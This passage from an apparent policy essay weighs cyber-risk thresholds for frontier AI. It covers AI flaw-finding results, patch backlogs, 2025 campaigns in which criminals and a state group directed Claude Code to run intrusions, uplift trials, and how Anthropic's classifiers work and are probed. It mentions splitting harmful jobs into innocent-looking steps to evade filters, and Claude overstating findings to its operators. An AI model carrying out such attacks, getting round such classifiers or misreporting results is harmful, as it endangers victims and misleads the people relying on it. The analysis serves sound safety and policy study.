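Suppose a model that crossed a cyber threshold would add 10 percent to a yearly cost of $500 billion, or $50 billion. If we count only the $13.8 trillion of output lost to COVID-19, a model that crossed a biological threshold would do the same expected damage by raising the yearly chance of an equally costly pandemic by about 1 in 280. Including deaths makes the required increase much smaller. xAI's definition of catastrophe lists a hundred deaths alongside $1 billion in damage, which works out to $10 million per death. At that value, the pandemic's 14.9 million deaths bring its total cost to about $163 trillion, and an increase of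 about 1 in 3,300 would be enough.

Nobody knows whether a model like Claude Opus 4 could have raised the chance by that much. Someone who wants to start a pandemic must still obtain materials and do laboratory work, whereas a model can act directly on computers. But the required increase is small enough that a cautious developer could reasonably treat L as larger for biology. There is also a good case for giving an irreversible catastrophe more weight than its expected cost alone would justify.

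Although L is lower for cyber, it can still be large. Suppose it is $50 billion a year, and safeguards would prevent half of that and cost $1 billion a year, including the legitimate work they block. The break-even chance would be 4 percent. These inputs are guesses, and L would be much smaller if attackers could switch to another tool. But if the guesses are anywhere near right, the limited harm of a single attack cannot by itself justify waiting for proof that a model has crossed the dangerous level, let alone having no cyber threshold.

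## AI that finds software flaws: does the value to defenders justify lighter safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI also treated cyber risk less cautiously than biological risk because they expected defenders to benefit from models that find software flaws. Attackers can use these models too, but the software's owner can test the code before release, when attackers can't yet reach it, and can send one fix to every customer. On this view, an AI developer that blocks security requests deprives defenders of a useful tool, while attackers use whatever other tools they can get.

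The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warns that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed while they wait for the best security tools. OpenAI reasoned similarly in December 2025. According to SC Media, the company noted that attack and defense share the same foundation, and chose to train and monitor its models rather than restrict their knowledge or general access to them.

The argument has some support in theory. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) summarizes a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe. When an attacker and the software's owner both invest little in finding flaws, extra investment helps the attacker, because the owner has probably missed whatever the attacker finds. Once both invest a lot, it helps the owner instead, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and the owner can eventually find nearly all of them.

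A toy example shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, both sides independently find the same share of them, and the owner repairs every flaw it finds:

| Share each side finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

As tools improve for both sides, the number of flaws attackers can use rises at first and then falls. The example also assumes that the owner repairs every flaw it finds. If the owner found 90 percent of the flaws but had repaired only half of those, the attacker could use about 50 flaws instead of 9.

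Real programs also change constantly, and each change can add new flaws. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI might affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether AI will favor attackers or defenders.

### Why biology looked different

COVID-19 illustrates why Anthropic was less hopeful about defenses in biology. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Mass vaccination in Western countries began only in December, after governments had reported about 1.5 million deaths. Most of the delay came from trials, manufacturing and delivery, which a better AI model can't speed up nearly as much as design.

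A software company can fix a flaw before anyone attacks, and the patch needs no manufacturing, but nobody can rewrite the human body to remove the weaknesses that a pathogen exploits.

### What AI has found and fixed

The most carefully measured test was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' AI systems searched real open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse) for flaws that DARPA had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 25 percent. Some early reports give lower success rates for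 the final because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws.

Because DARPA knew where the planted flaws were, it could also count the misses. Seven systems together missed nine flaws, and a single missed flaw may be enough for an attacker.

The systems also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. They produced patches for 11, all in Java programs and none in C programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. By March 2026 the teams had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

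Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, is the clearest example of a defender acting before attackers could exploit a flaw. Its first real find, in 2024, was in SQLite, a very widely used database engine. The developers fixed the flaw before release. ITPro quotes Google as saying it believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable flaw of its type in widely used software. In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which Google said only attackers knew about, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google reported it for patching before they could use it. However, Google Cloud's account suggests that Google already knew attackers were planning to use a flaw, so Big Sleep may have been following a lead rather than searching without one.

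Big Sleep also gave an early sign of a later problem, which was getting flaws fixed after AI had found them. When Google announced 20 more flaws found by Big Sleep in August 2025, the software's maintainers had not yet fixed them, according to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*.

The number of flaws found with AI rose sharply in 2026. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of Chrome, more than in the previous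 23 versions combined. Earlier in the year, Google's AI agent found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself and publishes the results on a dashboard. As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers, the people who look after the code, and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Most of the reported flaws had not gone through outside review, so some may not be real.

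These are the main results so far:

| Effort | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Chrome 149 and 150, all methods | not given | not given | 1,072 |
| Anthropic's open-source scan | 37,966 candidates | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |
| Trail of Bits' open-source project | 2,036 potential bugs | not given | 466 |

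Mozilla and Google were repairing their own products, and their totals include only flaws they had fixed. Anthropic and Trail of Bits, a security company, depended on maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic also distinguishes between companies repairing their own code and those depending on maintainers. Companies using one of its public models on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

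Some of Anthropic's figures are also disputed. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked them about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but a detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. The totals for "serious" flaws may therefore be much too high. But even if the true totals are much lower, AI had plainly found more real flaws than maintainers could handle.

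### From discovery to repair

By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to a snapshot of its dashboard posted to a mailing list at Openwall (2026). Over the next 164 days, the company reported about 21 a day and maintainers patched about three. The patched share rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Patching takes time, and the true backlog is probably smaller because some maintainers don't announce their patches. Even in May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

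*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the handling of software flaws as a queue. If flaws arrive faster than people can check them, repair them and install the fixes, the queue grows and people sort it less well. In that case, finding flaws faster is not enough to make anyone safer.

A patch must also reach users' machines. Organizations have the most reason to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, but Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that they fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the typical organization had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. Exploited flaws became the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31 percent of breaches. Nearly all of these data predate the surge in discoveries in 2026.

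Attackers have become much faster at exploiting software flaws. Google's security researchers found that the average time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, puts it at an estimated minus seven days for 2025, so the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

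This average covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71. A negative average also partly supports the case for AI flaw-finding, because faster patching can't stop an attack on a flaw that the owner doesn't know about. Finding the flaw before attackers do can prevent the attack.

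A public patch can help attackers. Once Google's engineers add a repair to Chrome's public code, anyone can study it, work out the flaw and attack users who haven't yet updated. Google estimates that sorting, repairing, testing and releasing take one to two days, but the update takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks, so keeping the details secret until a patch is ready offers less protection.

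Installing patches faster has its own risks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. That month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, among others, and press reports suggested that rushed patching was breaking systems.

These delays count more heavily against open release than against AI flaw-finding in general. If only defenders know about a flaw, leaving it unrepaired for a few months makes users no less safe than before. The danger grows when attackers get a model that can find the same flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first time its researchers caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped develop.

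### Hospitals, small firms and old equipment

Murphy and Stone call organizations that invest little in security and depend on old software "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

This neglect used to be fairly rational. Skilled attackers were scarce, so they mostly chose more profitable targets. AI makes each extra attack cheaper, so a dentist's office or a small manufacturer may become worth attacking. Many attacks on small firms are already opportunistic, according to Verizon, as quoted in the Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* (2026). Attackers look for stolen passwords or unpatched devices rather than for a particular victim.

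Hospitals and utilities also often run customized equipment on which they can't easily test a patch, and sometimes can't install one at all. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, and others couldn't get permission to use them. Trail of Bits had more success with medical devices, working with the US health department, healthcare providers and their suppliers.

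Much of the harm from cyberattacks has nothing to do with undiscovered flaws, so a model that finds flaws in code does little to prevent it. In Verizon's healthcare data, 20 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 14 percent with phishing and 11 percent with stolen credentials.

So R Street's warning fits banks better than hospitals. A large bank writes much of its own software and can fix the flaws a model finds. A hospital mostly waits for suppliers to fix flaws, so it benefits if Microsoft or a device maker has the model, provided that someone installs the update. Small firms gain most from products that update themselves, such as Chrome.

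### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give a model to selected users instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes "differential access", which means deciding who gets AI cyber abilities in a way that favors defenders. In one scenario, vetted security researchers and open-source developers get a flaw-finding agent before its general release. IAPS would promote wide use of lower-risk abilities and control the distribution of medium-risk ones, giving certain defenders priority. The report came out almost a year before Anthropic tried something similar with Mythos Preview.

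Restricting access to the best models gives defenders time. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare it to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful only if people prepare for its end. They cite past trends suggesting that models anyone can download trail the best ones by about eight months. They propose that governments use that time to decide which defenders need help first, turn general models into tools that a water company can use, and send engineers to install them. As an example, they describe an American program spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

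They also acknowledge that restricting access delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check, and divides organizations into those with the model and those without it. Anthropic's initial partners were mostly large American companies. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved, and that developers lack the government's classified intelligence about threats when they choose which defenders get access.

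### Vaccines, surveillance and DNA screening

If defensive value is a reason for lighter safeguards in cyber, it should count in biology too. Researchers can use models to design vaccines, spot new pathogens in wastewater and improve the screening of DNA orders. Some of this work closely resembles software security. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed them. The researchers had worked with suppliers on a fix before publishing.

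One reply is that biology filters can usually be narrower. Most vaccine and surveillance work doesn't require instructions for making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, while a security engineer often has to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw matters. Blocking dangerous requests therefore hinders defenders less in biology. This reply works for most researchers, but not for the few who study the most dangerous pathogens and need vetted access.

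The other reply is that biological defenses arrive too late. That is true of vaccines but much less true of screening, which can stop an attacker before anyone needs treatment. Speed also gives cyber defenders less of an advantage than it seems to. A median of 43 days to fix a flaw is far shorter than the 11 months it took to begin mass vaccination, but attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, or before a patch exists. Cyber defenders have a clear advantage with software that updates itself, but little or none with a hospital machine that nobody can patch.

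### When to release openly and when selectively

A model's value to defenders supports releasing it openly when it adds little to what attackers can already do, because withholding it would then mainly hurt the many small developers who could have used it to check their own code. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which did poorly on the harder cyber tests, fit this description fairly well in mid-2025.

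Selective release makes more sense when a model is well ahead of public tools and finds flaws faster than people can fix them. A few dozen companies and open-source projects maintain software that almost everyone uses, so giving them the model first provides much of the benefit to defenders. Open release would provide more, but it would also let attackers search for the same flaws during the months when most remain unpatched.

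Letting selected defenders keep using the model lowers C, the cost of safeguards in the break-even rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that blocking all security work would cost defenders $10 billion a year, that the model would add $50 billion a year in harm if it had crossed the threshold, and that safeguards would prevent half of that harm. The break-even chance that the model has crossed the threshold is then 40 percent. If access for selected defenders preserves 80 percent of the model's defensive value, C falls to $2 billion and the break-even chance to 8 percent. Some attackers would get in through the selected users, which would raise the break-even chance a little. But a developer that counts the whole value of cyber defense as the cost of safeguards is assuming that it would have to block everyone.

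The value to defenders is therefore a poor reason for having no cyber threshold at all, since reaching a threshold could trigger selective access instead of a ban. Anthropic had raised that option in its own 2025 policy. OpenAI tightened its controls on its model Astra in August 2026, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still maintained that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

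The case for releasing a model only to selected defenders weakens as rival developers catch up. Once attackers can download a model that is about as good, the restrictions mostly keep the original model from defenders who were not selected.

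## AI-assisted attacks of 2025: did attackers already have the tools?

Blocking a model achieves little if attackers can do the same damage without it. By 2025 anyone could download a network scanner or a password cracker for free. Leaked malware circulated online, and criminals sold exploit kits (bundles of ready-made attacks on known flaws) and rented out ransomware for a share of the proceeds. A model that wrote one more scanner would add almost nothing to what attackers already had. Biology had no equivalent supply of ready-made tools. A novice could find scientific papers, but few people could make a weapon from them without expert help, so a model that supplied the expertise might add a great deal.

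### What counts as new

OpenAI makes a version of this comparison when it requires that a danger be "net new", meaning that the outcome could not have been achieved "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of about 2021.

The word "or" in OpenAI's definition means that an old kind of attack can still count as new. Ransomware gangs were already extorting many organizations at once in 2021. If one person can now do a gang's work, or do it for a tenth of the price, the attack is new in OpenAI's sense even if every tool in it is old. It would still have to cause severe harm, and a single extortion campaign falls far short of OpenAI's definition of that. Real campaigns can therefore show whether AI changes who can attack and how much, but those known from 2025 can't show that the result would be catastrophic.

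OpenAI's High threshold for biology measures a model against the tools available in 2021, but its High threshold for cyber does not. A model's contribution includes everything AI has added since 2021 if the baseline is that year's tools, but it might be very small if the baseline is the best rival model of 2025. The first comparison helps a developer judge how dangerous AI has become. The second helps it judge how much harm its own safeguards can prevent, since a blocked attacker may switch to a rival. The claim that attackers already have the tools can refer to older tools, such as scanners and exploit kits, or to rival models, and the availability of rival models is not evidence that the older tools were enough.

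### Data extortion in August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

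Many of the criminal's tools were ordinary. The criminal ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many hacking tools, and picked victims by scanning for vulnerable devices. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and sorted the stolen records. It also adapted a public tool and wrote new code to evade antivirus software.

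The AI then analyzed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Scanners don't do this, and a gang would normally have needed a person to read the files.

Anthropic gave no percentage for Claude's share of the work, and its descriptions of the case are not quite consistent. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had still been closely involved in this earlier case, directing operations. The later description is probably the safer one to rely on. Anthropic said little about Claude's errors, except that some of its first attempts to hide malware failed.

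Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity along with another detection method, and shared technical details with partners.

### Espionage in November 2025

The attackers in the second case had more resources and more valuable targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose activity the company detected in mid-September. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

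The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

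The group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote its own code mostly to connect those tools to Claude. Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed the operation.

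Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, and notified the affected organizations and the authorities. It improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic wrote that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. A day after publication, it corrected the summary to say that Claude had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, rather than thousands per second.

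Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified about the campaign to Congress that December. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he gives a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. He also said that most of the intrusion attempts failed and that Claude applied existing methods at scale, without producing fundamentally new techniques.

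### The case that little was new

Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", as quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organizations could use to check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked to automate cyberattacks*.

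Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had its own stake in whether they were regulated.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies and research labs but did not want to publish them. Klein accepted that the operation was not fully autonomous, since people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part. The full report applies the figure of 80 to 90 percent to tactical work, while the summary applies it to "the campaign". Counting the months or weeks of preparation would give a lower number.

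Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the group could have done with standard tools. Anthropic's ten-person estimate addresses that question, but it is a judgment by the company's own investigators, who had no comparison group. State hackers have also long had the advantage without AI, as Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) points out, so this group might well have broken into some of the same networks anyway.

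Wider data also show that attackers mostly used AI for familiar techniques. Verizon worked with Anthropic to classify how malicious users used Claude, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. Verizon said the main effect so far was operational, "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). Verizon (2026) concluded that defenders needed to be more focused and agile but did not need to make radical changes.

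These findings are good evidence that AI had not given attackers new methods by 2025. They are much weaker evidence about the scale of attacks, because a classification of techniques gives the same result whether attackers use a common technique once or a thousand times.

Existing detections protect only the organizations that have installed them. Daniel Card, another security professional quoted by The Stack, mocked the alarm, saying that many organizations can't enforce decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers already seriously damage them with simple scripts. That is a fair reason to doubt that attackers need highly capable AI. But if simple scripts are enough, a model could do a lot of harm just by running them nonstop against many more organizations.

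### How much more one attacker can do

Some simple arithmetic shows why automation matters even when the methods are old. Suppose that people's time is the only thing limiting the number of attacks, and that a model takes over a share *a* of the work. Each person can then carry out 1 / (1 − *a*) times as many attacks:

| Share of work the model does | Attacks per person | Successful attacks per person if the success rate halves |
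|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many | 0.63 times as many |
| 50% | 2 times as many | the same number |
| 80% | 5 times as many | 2.5 times as many |
| 90% | 10 times as many | 5 times as many |

Anthropic's two estimates for the espionage campaign roughly agree on this basis. A share of 90 percent gives the ten-person team, while 80 percent would give a team of five. The last column shows that a high failure rate is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who fails twice as often can still achieve much more than without the model if it does most of the work.

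Attackers are limited by more than time. Extortionists must find victims who can pay, negotiate with them and launder the money, and a spy agency can read only a limited amount of stolen data, though Claude helped with that too. Building the software that directs the model also takes skilled work, as Klein said, but most of that work only has to be done once. The group could use the same software against every target, and other attackers could copy or buy something similar.

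An increase much smaller than tenfold would still matter. If time were the only limit, a model that did one-sixth of attackers' work would let them carry out 20 percent more attacks. If losses rose in proportion, that would add $100 billion to annual losses, based on GovAI's estimate of the cost of cybercrime.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each for risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The espionage group scored 100. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalog of attackers' methods. The median was 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many as the group did. The group differed from other attackers in how it chained ordinary techniques together and let Claude carry them out.

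Few others had got that far. About 69 percent of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools of a kind criminals could already download or buy. Only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. This supports the skeptics' view of the typical attacker in 2025.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic also designed the score itself and analyzed only accounts it knew enough about. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28), so skilled attackers were not reliably the ones who got the most from Claude.

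### People with and without AI

Neither campaign shows what AI does for a novice. Klein described the extortion case as an example of what one sophisticated attacker could now do without a team, and the spies had state backing. To measure the effect on less skilled people, researchers need a trial in which some participants have AI and others don't.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best such trial. RAND, an American research organization, ran it for the British government's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three chains of attack, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and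 Claude Opus 4.1.

Access to AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI, and differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, perhaps because it gave them enough basic skill and motivation to keep going.

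A trial of this size could easily miss an effect that mattered. If about half the participants were novices, with about 40 in each group, the margin of error on a difference in completion rates could be as large as 22 percentage points either way. An 18-point gain would then be indistinguishable from chance, yet it would greatly increase the number of capable attackers if it held outside the trial.

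Safeguards also affected the results. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore tested the models as the public got them, and does not show how much they could have helped a novice if the safeguards had been removed. OpenAI tests models without safeguards when it assesses them against its thresholds.

More important, the trial tested an older way of using AI than the one real attackers had already adopted. Participants used the models as chatbots, asking for advice and then doing the work themselves. The criminals' and spies' campaigns in 2025 both used Claude Code, which can run commands on its own, and so did 80 percent of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.

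RAND's follow-up shows how much this may have mattered. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used plain instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The human participants had been given eight hours and had mostly failed the harder challenges.

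The models were also newer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. Nobody was defending the target systems, whereas a real company might notice an intruder. Still, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now do complex tasks that novices and fairly technical users could not do in 2025. The researchers needed no special talent to get results, which answers part of Tentler's objection.

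However, evidence from a competition suggests that AI helps skilled people more than novices. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 teams of people alone in a three-day contest. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams were much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those that used AI may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the espionage campaign, in which skilled people used a model to do far more of what they could already do.

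### Old tools and a threshold about scale

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber concerns bottlenecks and automation, and the danger it describes is a larger volume of existing attacks. Existing scanners and malware are almost a precondition for that danger, not evidence against it, because a model can automate an attack most easily when the tools for it already exist. An objection could instead rest on evidence that attackers were not held back by a lack of skilled labor, or that models did not yet save much of that labor.

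The models of mid-2025 provide some evidence of the second kind. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent did poorly on hard tests, and RAND's later trial found that chatbots from about that time gave little measurable help. The espionage campaign, however, is evidence that models had begun to save skilled labor. It would not clearly have met OpenAI's threshold, because people built the system and approved each major step, and the campaign failed against most targets. But it closely resembled one of the dangers Anthropic had placed at its informal ASL-3 level, in which a model lets experts attack many targets at once. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

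The argument that attackers already had the tools is stronger when "tools" means other AI models. Graham told Congress that many models then available might soon be able to carry out such an attack, and Claude's safeguards don't restrict other models. Yet a Chinese state group presumably had access to Chinese models, and it chose an American one whose maker was likely to catch it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the group wanted to be seen. The simpler explanation is that Claude worked better for the job. If so, rival models were not yet full substitutes in late 2025, and blocking attackers from the best model would have hindered them somewhat, at least until the others caught up.

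## Classifiers and vetted access: why security requests are harder to refuse

A developer has to tell attackers' requests from defenders' to hinder only the attackers. xAI argued in 2025 that this was much harder in cyber than in biology, and gave this as its reason for filtering only biology. Anthropic's experience supports the claim that cyber is harder. Anthropic had a working method for biology by May 2025, but that method does not carry over well to security work.

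### How the biology classifiers work

To build its classifiers, Anthropic began with a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules sort uses of the model into forbidden uses, clearly permitted uses, and borderline uses that might be legitimate but could also help someone build a weapon. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial requests and answers of each kind, then trained language models on them to block harmful exchanges and let the rest through. Artificial examples are useful because there are few real requests from bioterrorists to learn from. The classifiers check an answer as Claude writes it, so they can stop it partway.

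Slower, more accurate monitors check conversations afterwards, too late to stop an answer. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report ways to get past the classifiers. When someone finds one, the company generates many variations on it and retrains the classifiers, aiming to close the gap within days or weeks.

Some biologists need answers that the classifiers block. To qualify for an exemption, an organization must already have a relationship with Anthropic and pass checks on its legitimacy, basic security and record of following the company's rules. Anthropic keeps monitoring exempt organizations and can restore the blocks.

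According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of this method increased computation by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a two-stage design that needs less computation. A probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally as it writes, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to determine whether to block them.

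Cunningham and colleagues ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. It flagged one in 2,000 requests. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run a model like Claude Opus 4. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness, but no technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

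The one-in-2,000 figure is an average over all of Claude's users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so biologists probably met refusals much more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Classifiers suited the danger Anthropic was worried about in 2025, a novice who would need help repeatedly over a long period. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with the hardest steps toward a biological weapon, so they could obstruct such a project without blocking much else.

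### The same code for attack and defense

An engineer who writes an exploit to test a hospital's login server needs the same code as an intruder. The two cases differ in who owns the server and whether the owner agreed to the test, and neither fact appears in the code. Either person can claim ownership or permission in the request.

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories its cyber classifiers use for Claude Fable 5, a model it had released to the public the month before:

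| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits, moving between machines in a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
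| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category because it covers much of a security professional's daily work. Anthropic wrote that only context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorization. Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as avoiding detection.

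Anthropic treats finding a flaw as high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, and as low-risk if they could. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a rival releases a better model.

Attackers can also split a harmful job into steps that each look innocent. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex and considers it under-studied. A would-be bioterrorist could try this too, but many steps in a cyberattack are ordinary work for programmers and administrators, such as listing the machines on a network or writing a script to copy files.

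### What a 1 percent error rate costs

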